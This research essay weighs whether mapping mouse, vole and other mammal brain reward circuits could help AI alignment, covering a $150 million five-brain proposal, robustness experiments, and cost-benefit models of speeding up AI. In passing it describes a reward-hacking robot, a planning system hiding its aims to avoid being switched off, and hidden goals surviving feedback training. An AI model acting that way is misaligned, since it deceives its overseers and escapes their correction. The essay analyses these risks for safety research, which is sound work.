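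Byrnes cares about the order in which discoveries are made as well as how many there are. He thinks nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem, and look at the steering subsystem only where it interacts with the learning subsystem. In his view, they study how a reward changes the brain but rarely how the brain calculates the reward. If that continues, researchers will be even more likely to reproduce the brain's ability to learn before its capacity for kindness.

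### Rewards for machines

In reinforcement learning, programmers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. A bad rule can produce a capable system with the wrong aims. For example, a household robot that earned points whenever its owner smiled might learn to tell comforting lies, and a cleverer one might find a drug that made the owner smile all day.

Developers now choose a reward by trial and error: they train a system, see what it does, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this method to fail once a system plans well enough to foresee the correction, because it could then hide its aims until nobody can switch it off. The reward would have to be roughly right before that point and keep working as the system continued to learn in the real world. Byrnes compares careful early training to a good childhood, whose lessons people often drop as adults when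 other habits suit them better.

Most people keep some concern for others through decades of learning. They also tend to want their friends to be happy, and would be unhappy to discover that a friend had only been pretending to be. A good account of human social drives should explain why a friend's smile alone doesn't satisfy people. It might show what the brain accepts as evidence of another person's distress, or when an innate reaction corrects a learned prediction.

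Developers would probably draw principles from such an account, since a copy of a vole's circuit would be useless in a program without a vole's senses. They could write a candidate principle into the reward of a simulated agent and test whether the agent stayed considerate in situations it had not met in training. Byrnes wants a research field devoted to reward function design, which has a few ideas so far, such as rewarding curiosity or inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. He also thinks the field still lacks the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts work, so a map could arrive before anyone knew how to use it.

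### Five brains for $150 million

Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio, proposed federal funding for this idea in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They want Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. About $50 million of the total would go to equipment and $100 million to running costs. A temporary non-profit would use the money to map five brains from four species and publish the results openly.

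Marblestone and Payne hope that comparing the brains of several mammals will show which reward circuits mammals share and which are associated with a particular social life. Two of the brains would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse, and a third from a prairie vole, because prairie voles form lasting pairs. The comparison would also include tree shrews, which are highly territorial and closer to primates than mice and voles are, and naked mole-rats, which live in cooperative colonies somewhat like those of ants and may have evolved a different way to reward cooperation.

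| Year | Planned results |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Working microscopes and images of a 10-cubic-millimetre sample |
| 2 | Complete map of a male mouse brain, with cell types and main neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Labels for the reward circuits, and an online viewer that AI laboratories can search |
| 4 | Maps of three more species, and a public event where alignment researchers look for steering circuits |
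| 5 | Final datasets, access for outside users, and a workshop with government agencies on medical and brain-inspired technology |

The timetable looks optimistic. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so the second year's map would be fifty times the size of the first year's sample, and software would have to do nearly all the proofreading. The budget works out at $30 million per brain, while Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. The schedule gives no year for the female mouse. A tree shrew's brain weighs more than six times as much as a mouse's, so it would probably take more microscope time than the other four brains together.

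Both proposers have a stake in the method. Payne's company would supply much of the technology, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio. They disclose this in the proposal and probably know the costs better than most people, but an independent estimate would be worth having before Congress pays.

The choice of animals also has a scientific weakness, because with one brain for most species, researchers could not easily tell a difference between species from a difference between individuals. Voles are also the best-known case in which a social difference may depend on more than wiring. In 1992 Thomas Insel and Lawrence Shapiro found that prairie voles and the less faithful montane voles have oxytocin receptors in different parts of the brain. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues added receptors for a related hormone to one brain region in male meadow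 voles, which don't normally form pairs, and the males began to prefer a familiar partner. A map that left out receptors might miss the cause of the pair bonding that makes prairie voles worth mapping.

Marblestone and Payne also promise benefits besides safer AI. They expect the maps to help with autism, schizophrenia and depression, which may involve subtle differences in long-range wiring. That benefit does not depend on any theory of AI. They also offer the US Department of Energy "a concrete wiring template" for energy-efficient computer chips, and say the project would train students in brain-inspired AI engineering. More efficient chips and brain-inspired AI would raise capabilities, so the proposal promotes both sides of the race between AI capabilities and safety that worries Byrnes.

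### The White House version

The proposal appears in the White House's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report on how the US government should fund research. The report uses brain mapping as an example of work that suits neither a student's three-year project nor a single company. It describes a "hypothetical X-Lab" that would map reward and motivation circuits in several small mammals, and cites Marblestone and Payne in an endnote. (X-Labs is a new National Science Foundation programme for independent research teams outside universities.) The White House expects the maps to provide a "biological reference architecture" for more robust AI systems, based on how brains restrain impulses and serve long-term goals.

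The idea therefore has high-level support but no money yet. In the memo that accompanied the report, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026), the president's science adviser and budget director, told agencies what to favour in their 2028 budgets. They listed neuroscience among the biological sciences and encouraged agencies to consider models like X-Labs, but the national missions they named are AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors. An agency could fund a mapping project under this guidance but isn't required to.

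Neuroscientists mostly worried about where the money would come from. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics* quotes Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah, who fears that large projects will squeeze out curiosity-driven research. Jeff Lichtman, a pioneer of connectomics at Harvard, pointed out that the field began in universities and would not exist if everyone in it had wanted to get rich. Insel, the vole researcher who later directed the National Institute of Mental Health, called the report "kind of out of touch" with what was happening to American science. None of the scientists in the article discussed AI safety.

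Recent funding cuts give their worry a basis. According to The New York Times (2025), Congress cut the NIH BRAIN Initiative, which supports work towards a mouse brain map, by 40% in 2024, and President Trump signed a further 20% cut in March 2025. If the second cut applied to the reduced budget, the programme kept 48% of its earlier funding. A new $150 million project would do less for the field if it replaced existing mapping work.

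### Other ways neuroscience might help

Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and Payne, surveyed the wider field in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They described seven routes from neuroscience to safer AI, only some of which need a connectome.

| Route | How it might make AI safer |
| --- | --- |
| Copy how the senses represent the world | AI systems would be harder to fool |
| Build digital twins of animals, with bodies | Researchers could study safe behaviour in a model they can inspect |
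| Simulate brains in biological detail | A faithful model might keep the original's good qualities |
| Design more human-like cognitive architectures | Systems might reason and cooperate more as people do |
| Fine-tune AI on brain recordings | Recordings might convey things that human ratings leave out |
| Infer what the brain trains itself to achieve | Developers could borrow its rewards |
| Use neuroscience methods to look inside AI | Developers might detect bad aims |

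The AI model of mouse visual cortex used in MICrONS is a kind of digital twin, but it has no body and no social interaction. Byrnes cares most about recovering a social reward function from a mammal's brain, which nobody appears to have done.

Neuroscience has already contributed to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. Researchers now break a language model's activity into separate features with a method descended from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain cells in the visual cortex, but that idea didn't require a brain map. Byrnes also doubts that interpretability alone could make a brain-like system safe. Such a system might hold millions of learned ideas and keep changing them as it ran, and a company that stopped to check them all would lose to a less careful rival.

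#### Experiments on robustness

The best measurements concern robustness, the ability to keep working when the input is unusual or someone has tampered with it. Li and colleagues trained a network using mouse brain data, and it was more robust than an ordinary one, though a blur filter could probably have produced much of the same improvement.

In a simpler experiment in 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, in front of an ordinary image-recognition network. They set the model's filters to match published recordings from monkeys and added random noise like that of real neurons. Then they trained the rest of the network as usual and compared the combined network with the same network without the cortex model.

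| Pictures | Ordinary network | With the simulated visual cortex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 75.6% correct | 71.7% correct |
| With noise, blur or similar damage | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| Altered by an attacker who knows the network | 16.4% | 51.1% |

Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points, averaged over the two kinds of altered picture, and the network did about 3 points better than the best standard defence. The team also removed parts of the front end one at a time and found that they worked best together. But almost all the gain was against attackers, and the network became slightly worse at ordinary pictures.

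Shahd Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a network both to recognise pictures and to predict recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Adding the recordings made it better at recognising pictures with kinds of distortion absent from its training, and it did nearly as well as a network trained partly on noisy pictures. An engineer who knew which distortions to expect could therefore have got a similar result without brain recordings.

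These experiments show that brain data can make image recognition more reliable, but a system that recognizes images reliably can still have bad goals. The experiments also used recordings of brain activity, so they are weak evidence for funding maps of the brain's wiring.

### Whether human-like drives would suit today's AI

The largest uncertainty, which Marblestone acknowledges in Asterisk, is whether language models can become generally intelligent without learning continuously as brains do. If they can, he writes, Byrnes's model "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety". Even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

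Byrnes expects language models to fall short. He thinks they are nowhere near able, for example, to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He argues that they get most of their abilities by imitating people, which makes them fairly easy to instruct but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. But developers still build the strongest AI on language models, and those models can do increasingly long and original work, so his prediction looks less likely to be right than it did when he began the series in 2022.

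The research might still be useful if he loses the bet. Developers now give language models a lot of reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, and those rewards can go wrong too. Marblestone and Payne argue that training on human ratings changes outward behaviour but seems to leave hidden goals untouched, comparing the result to a sociopath who passes for cooperative. Their claim is too strong, because such training does change a model's internal workings, but nobody can yet reliably check what aims it produces.

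Some general principles from the brain could carry over to AI. Mammals have several reward systems that sometimes compete, and a developer could test whether a language model with several competing rewards is harder to corrupt than one with a single score. An innate reaction to a baby's cry would be much harder to transfer, because a language model has no childhood in which to learn what the reaction should attach to. The principles easiest to transfer are also the ones a developer might think of without a map, which is a problem for the five-brain proposal.

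### From voles to people

Animal circuits can at best supply some of the ingredients of human morality. Prairie voles are devoted to their mates but often hostile to strangers, and naked mole-rats may attack members of other colonies. An AI system with a faithful copy of these drives would be loyal only to a small group, so it would not be aligned. Researchers would have to copy the parts that produce care without the parts that restrict it, and the two may be hard to separate.

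Byrnes shares some of this concern. He has said that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, and he would prefer maps of human brains. Those maps need not cover the whole brain. The human hypothalamus is about 4 cubic centimetres, the volume of about eight mouse brains. If mapping a mouse brain cost $30 million, as Marblestone and Payne hope, mapping the human hypothalamus would cost around $240 million. The brainstem is several times larger. Mapping these regions would still be far cheaper than producing a whole human connectome, and mapping mouse brains would be good practice for that work.

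Human morality also depends on argument, law and upbringing. In Byrnes's theory, these attach innate drives to new things, which would explain why people with much the same drives have defended very different moral codes. Developers who understood the drives might therefore know how to build an AI system that can care about a moral code, but they still would not know which code it would end up with.

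### Whether values make sense without the rest of the mind

Some people who accept Benson-Tilsen's warning about emulation might also doubt that this safer-looking research can succeed. What people value depends on how they form concepts, imagine the future and revise their goals. On this view, researchers can't understand values without also learning about the core of intelligence, which is the dangerous part.

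Byrnes replies that people already know roughly how this kind of learning works, from artificial systems that learn a model of the world and plan for reward. They know enough to ask what a given reward would do to such a learner, even without knowing the brain's version in detail. Similarly, a doctor can learn a lot about appetite without knowing how the cortex stores the memory of a meal.

This is convincing for simple drives. For kindness, the hard part is the link between the innate circuit and the learned idea, and that link is inside the learning subsystem. Byrnes himself expects to find most Thought Assessors in and around the striatum. So the research would have to study part of the subsystem it was supposed to avoid for safety, though it might not have to uncover the cortex's rule for changing its synapses.

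### Better rewards can also make AI more capable

Knowledge of the steering subsystem could help make AI more capable even if it revealed nothing about the cortex. Marblestone thinks AI developers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, while the signals that drive learning remain "deeply underexplored". Someone trying to build stronger AI could take that as a reason to study those signals. Rewards for play and exploration help young animals learn skills quickly, and a similar reward might do the same for a machine.

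Brain recordings that might convey human values to an AI model can also simply improve its performance. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models got better at tasks that depend on meaning.

Some drives are more dangerous to understand than others. An account of curiosity might help a company a lot in building a better AI programmer, while an account of why mice comfort one another would probably help little. Byrnes similarly rates reward function design in general four stars out of five as a research priority, but gives it five when it aims specifically at alignment. But a whole-brain map covers every drive, so researchers could only be selective later, when choosing which circuits to study.

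### Whether the results would come in time

If the five-brain project were funded in October 2027, when the American government's 2028 budget year begins, and kept to its schedule, it would deliver a map of a mouse brain in late 2029 and finish in late 2032. Marblestone thinks testing the theory would require large mapping projects and new research groups, and that even then the work would probably take "more than a few years to bear fruit". Useful advice for AI developers might therefore arrive in the mid-to-late 2030s.

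When pressed, Byrnes says that superintelligent brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away, though it could easily be sooner or later. The advice would arrive in time for much of that range. If language models become superintelligent first, the advice will probably come too late to shape them.

Brain mapping has also tended to run late. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy to hope" for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s. A software engineer at a connectomics laboratory replied that even mapping a mouse brain in about a decade would be somewhat optimistic. No laboratory has yet finished a map of a whole mouse brain.

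AI could shorten the wait, and Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue in *From Pixels to Minds* that it will drive much of the coming progress in brain mapping. It can trace neurons and suggest what a circuit does, but experiments on living animals still have to run at the animals' own pace. If AI became good enough to do most of the interpretation, developers would already need a way to align it.

The project could map the mouse hypothalamus first, since it is roughly the size of the 10-cubic-millimetre sample planned for the first year. The sample would cut off connections to the rest of the brain, but researchers could start looking for social circuits at least a year before the whole-brain map was ready.

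## Weighing faster AI against better safety

A map of the brain's reward circuits could make AI safer and still do harm on balance, if the same project helped someone build dangerous AI much sooner. To compare the two effects, a funder has to put them in the same units. The simplest way is

net benefit = (p × R) − (m × c).

Here p is the chance that the project produces a useful safety result, which would reduce risk by R percentage points. The project is expected to bring dangerous AI forward by m months, and each lost month adds c percentage points of risk.

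Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mapping project has a 5% chance of reducing risk by one percentage point, for an expected reduction of 0.05 points. Suppose it also has a 2% chance of revealing something that brings AI forward by 12 months, for an expected loss of 0.24 months. If each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk, the expected increase is 0.024 points, and the project is worth doing. If the chance of speeding up AI is 5% instead, the added risk is 0.06 points and the project does more harm than good. The harm and benefit are equal when that chance is about 4.2%, and no reviewer could tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance by reading a grant proposal.

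The chance of a useful result has to account for every step that must succeed. The 5% in the example could be the product of a 20% chance that researchers discover something useful, a 50% chance that they do so in time and a 50% chance that they persuade AI developers to use it.

### What a month is worth

Nobody can measure any of the four inputs directly. Two are forecasts about future discoveries. The other two, the amounts of risk, are even harder to estimate because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes, although extra time helps little unless safety researchers can use it to reduce risk.

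Gan's economic model takes its main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example starts when AI can automate all software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The group also describes a safer route with a 40% risk, which Gan models as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing. The pause cuts the risk by 35 percentage points, or 2.9 points a month, nearly thirty times the figure in the example above. At that rate, even a 2% chance that the mapping project speeds up AI would add 0.7 points of risk.

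Many people think AI is less dangerous than that. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. The table below uses those figures as the risk at full speed and keeps Gan's assumption about how quickly safety research works.

| Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause | Risk removed per month of pause |
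| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 40% | 2.9 points |
| 25% | 10% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.3 points |

Even the lowest value is well above 0.1 points. But these values are for months just before the most dangerous systems arrive, when researchers have advanced models to study. A brain discovery that sped up AI years earlier would take away months of work on weaker systems, and those months are probably worth less.

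The results also depend on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory needs at least 17.2 months of all-out safety research to keep the monthly danger below a set limit, but it risks losing its lead over a rival if it takes more than 30 months in total. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

Delaying superintelligence can also add risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates step risk, which comes with a single event such as the invention of superintelligence, from state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. The paper concludes that delaying superintelligence by a year would probably reduce total risk, but that delaying it by centuries would not, because people would invent other dangerous technologies in the meantime. In Gan's model, a year's pause in which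 nobody learned anything would raise the risk from 75% to about 75.7%.

On the other side, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons to expand a technology slowly. People get time to prepare for its harms, and they learn how harmful it is while they can still change course. Counting only the lost safety research therefore understates the harm of AI arriving a month sooner.

### How much sooner AI would arrive

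Only one possible harm of brain research has an attempted estimate, the expected number of months by which it would speed up AI. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written by Claude, estimates this for a funder who spends $100 million on emulation before AGI by multiplying two fractions.

The first is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. A count of major AI innovations suggests 20% over the field's whole history, 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. A comparison of spending suggests 2% or less, since the world spends $2–4 billion a year on the relevant neuroscience and $100–200 billion on AI research and development. The central estimate is 3%, although djbinder thinks the most likely figure is zero. The spending comparison is weaker evidence than the count, because AI companies can read published neuroscience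 for free and so have little reason to fund it even if it is useful.

The second fraction is the project's share of relevant neuroscience, about 7% of one year's spending. Multiplying the two fractions gives 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. The low estimate is 0.2 days and the high one is 4. The date of AGI doesn't affect the answer, because with a longer wait neuroscience contributes more in total but the $100 million is a smaller part of it.

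The spending figures are inconsistent. The appendix uses $2–4 billion a year for the first fraction and $1–2 billion for the second, while the main text puts all basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion. The main text's figure would make the central estimate about 2.2 days.

djbinder treats a day as negligible, but the expected benefit of the same $100 million was only 0.03 basis points, or 0.0003 percentage points. At 0.1 points a month, losing 0.8 days costs about 0.0025 points, roughly eight times as much. Emulation research would break even only if a lost month added less than about 0.012 points of risk. So on djbinder's own estimates, the research is probably harmful unless delay is worth very little.

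The five-brain mapping project is more likely to be worthwhile. At the same rate, its $150 million budget would bring AI forward by about 1.2 days. If bringing AI forward by a month adds 0.1 points of risk, the project would add 0.004 points, and a 0.4% chance of removing one point would justify it. If a month adds 2.9 points, the project would need a chance of about 11%, which is high for a theory that nobody has tested in detail.

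These figures are averages across all neuroscience, but a laboratory trying to find the cortex's learning rule is much more likely to speed up AI than one tracing circuits in the hypothalamus. Averages can also hide a small chance of a large effect. The appendix allows for this by assuming a 20% chance per decade that AI research gets stuck and neuroscience then supplies the missing idea, saving five years. The expected saving is then one year per decade, or 10% of AI progress, and the estimate of how far the $100 million brings AI forward rises to about 2.6 days.

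### The dispute over acceptable acceleration

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen debated these trade-offs in 2026, in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Byrnes suggested that they might disagree mainly about strategy. Someone who wants to delay AGI for as long as possible can oppose everything that advances AI or neuroscience and only has to decide how strongly, while someone who also hopes to solve alignment has to find projects that help alignment much more than they help capabilities. Byrnes admitted that even his ideal mapping project might speed up AI, but he thought the chance was low enough to accept.

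Benson-Tilsen is close to the first position, with exceptions. He does not object to work that makes existing models better at narrow tasks, or to neuroscience that does not reveal the brain's learning algorithms. He distrusts the claim that a project will speed up AI a little and improve safety a lot. AI safety researchers have often said this about their own work, and he thinks the results were bad.

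Byrnes agreed about the results but called the conclusion an overreaction. He argued that it repeats the mistake of people who ignore every warning of disaster because earlier prophecies failed, without examining the new warning. A ban on all acceleration would also rule out nearly all published alignment research. Byrnes cited a paper that Benson-Tilsen had co-written on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Benson-Tilsen conceded the point and said in hindsight that the paper probably should have stayed unpublished. Byrnes wants acceleration to count heavily against research, but not so heavily that no benefit could outweigh it.

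Benson-Tilsen offered some rough numbers. He thinks AGI is more likely to be over 20 years away than under 20, so he would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within a decade. If that chance removed 0.1 percentage points of risk, the trade would be worthwhile only if each of the 24 lost months added less than 0.004 points. Almost anyone who worries about AI would refuse it. But Byrnes doesn't expect his mapping project to speed up AI by two years, and on the estimates above a project of that size would speed it up by a day or two. The two men therefore disagree at least as much about how much brain maps would speed up AI as about how much acceleration they would accept.

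Byrnes also proposed judging such projects by whether people need the discovery to build AGI. If they do, someone will make it before AGI arrives, and a safety researcher who publishes it early mainly saves AI developers time. But developers can build AGI without knowing how to give it kind motives, so people may never learn how unless someone sets out to find out. The same reasoning limits the harm from publishing early. If a rival laboratory would have found the cortex's learning rule six months later anyway, publishing it now brings AI forward by at most six months.

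#### The precedent of safety research

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* does not estimate how much public safety research has sped up AI. The best-known method that may have done so is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of answers people prefer when they compare several. Marblestone and Payne call it a workaround for alignment. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method then helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in money to develop more powerful models.

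It is unclear how much this sped up AI. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, argued in 2023 that simpler training on good examples would have made chatbots nearly as useful. The method also had some of its intended benefit, since it made models better at following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. The case shows that a safety method can have large commercial value, which is reason enough for a funder to be cautious, but whether the research did harm on balance remains an open question.

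#### How much to trust a good argument

Benson-Tilsen compares the funder to someone at a used-car lot. There is probably a good car somewhere, but a buyer who can't tell which one it is should shop elsewhere. This argument is sound if reviewers are bad at telling good projects from harmful ones. Suppose that one in ten proposed projects helps, the rest do harm, and reviewers approve 80% of the good ones. If they also approve 30% of the harmful ones, only 23% of approved projects are good, compared with 64% if they approve 5% of the harmful ones.

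Judging each argument on its merits, as Byrnes recommends, works only if the judges can spot bad arguments, and he has reason to doubt that many can. In the same exchange, he complained that sincere researchers often describe work on powerful new kinds of AI as safety research and convince their colleagues, and that regulators would be no harder to fool. Those observations support Benson-Tilsen's caution more than Byrnes seems to allow.

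Having several funders makes a harmful project more likely to go ahead, which is called the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders judge independently and each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one will fund it is 65%. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that the same effect helps good projects, because a safety technology needs only one willing funder. Brain mapping could be either kind of project, so having several funders brings both the benefit and the danger.

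### Whether fast AI progress makes the question irrelevant

Some people think brain research can no longer speed up AI much because AI companies are improving their systems so quickly without it, and the recent record supports them. AI also does a growing share of the leading companies' research, which leaves fewer problems for neuroscientists to solve first. Gan's model assumes that, with the same computing power, research would go ten times as fast with an AI better than top experts as with the first AI able to automate software engineering. A five-year mapping project that began at the start of that 18-month period would still be scanning brains when the period ended.

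Byrnes reached a similar view in 2023. He expected that if language models could lead to superintelligence, they would do so too soon for any other research programme to matter. He thought it more likely that they would stop short of superintelligence and that developers would eventually turn to learning algorithms like the cortex's. Brain research would then have large effects, both good and bad.

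Benson-Tilsen argues that new algorithms would gradually weaken a pause in AI development, because governments would struggle to police the theoretical work and small experiments that produce them. A learning rule taken from the brain would be especially troublesome if it let someone build powerful AI with little computing power, since inspectors could not find the project by looking for huge data centres.

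An unlikely stall can affect the calculation more than anything else. In this invented example, a useful safety result again removes one point of risk and each lost month adds 0.1 points.

| | AI keeps advancing quickly | Current methods stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the project speeds up AI | 1% | 5% |
| Time lost if it does | 1 month | 36 months |
| Expected cost | 0.001 points | 0.18 points |
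| Chance of a useful safety result in time | 0.5% | 10% |
| Expected benefit | 0.005 points | 0.10 points |
| Net benefit | +0.004 points | −0.08 points |

If the chance of a stall is 10%, the project is slightly harmful overall, and 95% of the expected harm comes from the possibility of a stall. If the chance is 2%, the project is slightly beneficial. It breaks even at just under 5%. AI progress shows no sign of stalling at present, which favours the project in this example, but few people would claim to know the chance of a stall that precisely.

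Fast AI progress reduces the safety benefit of brain maps as well as the risk that they speed up AI. Someone who says that brain maps will come too late to help developers build superintelligence can't also assume that they will come in time to help align it. In the example, if the stall has a 10% chance, it accounts for about 69% of the expected benefit. Byrnes accepts that the benefits will come slowly. He hopes for a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, and wants to start now because researchers would then need years to make sense of it. He thinks AGI is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within 20 years, so the benefits would come too late in many of the futures he considers likely.

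AI might bring both effects forward, since the tools that Jain and Lichtman expect to speed up brain mapping could also help someone find the cortex's learning rule. According to Gan, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that today's models make other safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, losing a month now means losing more safety research than it used to, and a brain map has to be weighed against faster ways of making AI safe.

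### Whether anyone can choose the order

All these calculations assume that funders can change which technologies arrive first. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this in 1955, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts. He thought the sciences were so intertwined that holding back the dangerous parts would, in the long run, mean stopping all technological progress. He wrote that even secret research stays separate from open research for only perhaps five years.

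Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture similarly holds that unless science effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important ability that technology makes possible. Neither view rules out differential technology development, which only needs to change when technologies arrive. If each month of delay reduced risk by 0.1 points, a temporary five-year delay would reduce it by 6 points.

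It is harder to tell in advance which discoveries are dangerous. Sandberg describes how Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber. Neuroscientists could misjudge a finding about synapses just as easily, especially if they know little about AI. The Collingridge dilemma makes this worse, because people can steer a technology most easily while it is new, when they know least about its effects.

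Quantum computing is a clearer case. Engineers know that quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so they are developing replacements before computers that powerful exist. The new encryption directly counters the threat and would be of little use to someone building a quantum computer. Sandberg thinks the strategy works best in cases like this, and less well for general-purpose technologies or those whose benefits are indirect.

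By that standard, brain mapping is a poor candidate, because its benefits for AI safety are indirect and others could use the same map for other purposes. Another of Sandberg's conditions is that extra money should make a large difference. Brain mapping does better on this one, because few laboratories study the circuits behind social drives.

Slowing dangerous research is also hard to coordinate, since one group's restraint achieves little if others carry on. Funding protective research requires less agreement and usually meets less resistance. Sandberg warns that this advantage disappears when people believe one field's gain is another's loss, as many neuroscientists already do about large mapping projects.

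## Whether neuroscientists should limit what they publish

Some AI safety researchers think neuroscientists should keep certain findings private. Funders influence what neuroscientists discover, but neuroscientists decide which of those discoveries to publish.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types it describes are relevant to brain research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled person needs. Sometimes knowing that somebody else has succeeded is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public.

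Bostrom listed neuroscience among the fields that could help people build AI, and AI among the technologies that could threaten humanity's survival. But he thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because knowledge brings such large benefits. Secrecy can also backfire, since a rival who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. For example, American physicists agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on nuclear fission, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had disappeared. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942.

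### Five things a laboratory could keep back

A mapping project produces several kinds of information, and the case for withholding each is different. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence about what maps reveal.

| What a laboratory could withhold | Use to an AI developer | How easily others could reproduce it | What medicine and science would lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
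| Raw microscope images | Very little without a huge amount of tracing | With difficulty, after months of microscope time | The chance to check the map and correct it |
| A finished map | Little from one adult animal, more from a series of animals at different stages of learning | With difficulty now, more easily as costs fall | A reference for studying almost any circuit or brain disease |
| Mapping tools | Indirect, by making such a series affordable | Fairly easily, since several groups have rival methods | Cheaper maps of healthy and diseased brains |
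| Trained models of a brain | Little if the model is fixed, perhaps a lot if it learns as the animal does | Easily, for anyone with the same recordings | A way to test ideas before experimenting on animals |
| An account of how the cortex learns | Possibly very large | Very easily, once someone has explained it | A better understanding of memory and its disorders |

The most dangerous item is also the hardest to contain, because it is so small. The images of the male fly take up about 160 terabytes, at one byte per pixel. HHMI Janelia's *Download the dataset*, a page run by the American research campus that led the mapping, offers the whole connection graph as a file of 1.1 gigabytes. A learning rule can fit on one line. Oja's rule, for example, is

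Δw = ηy(x − yw),

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, w is the strength of the synapse between them, and η sets how fast the synapse changes. A laboratory can keep 160 terabytes private by not paying to put them online. But anyone who hears a rule like this in a talk can write it down afterwards.

Scientists already publish accounts of how particular circuits learn, and an AI company helps them. In September 2026 Google Research described its part in a study of the elephantnose fish, led by Columbia University. The study combined a wiring map of part of the fish's hindbrain with other data to explain how the fish learns to predict its sensory input. Google called the result "the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date". The paper is probably of little use to AI developers, because the circuit resembles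 the cerebellum, not the cortex, and researchers had measured its main learning rule in the 1990s. But Google develops some of the world's strongest AI and helps make many of the best brain maps, so it would still have those maps if they were kept from the public.

No connectomics group appears to have a public policy of holding back results because they might speed up AI, though some have considered the connection. Payne, who runs E11 Bio, gave a talk recorded as *Connectomics & AI Safety @ Whole Brain Emulation Workshop 2024*. The following year, E11 Bio released an open-source package for processing microscope images and put a dataset on Amazon's open data service.

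### What happened to the fly map

The male fly map is the best recent example of how fast open brain data spread. The paper appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulated fly in *Minecraft*, controlled by a model with the map's wiring, according to *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Within two weeks, people had also put the digital fly to work parking a car, slicing kebabs and writing LinkedIn posts.

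Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes two more of the games. On 6 September the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced a version that was learning to play *Doom*. Each frame stimulated sensory neurons, a program turned the network's activity into game controls, and damage to the player stimulated two dopamine neurons as a training signal. The next day Jessica Paquette posted a version that played *Super Mario 64*. Mario jumped about and kept walking into walls. Paquette said an AI model had written all the code.

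Specialists had access to the map for almost eleven months before the craze began in September, so the craze does not show that open data reach everyone within days. According to HHMI Janelia's *Release notes*, the first version went online on 5 October 2025 and version 1.0 on 8 June 2026. FlyWire's *What's New?*, the update log of a site where scientists explore fly brain maps, lists the male map among its additions for the last quarter of 2025. The change in September was in publicity. Google's announcement alone had 16.8 million views, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026).

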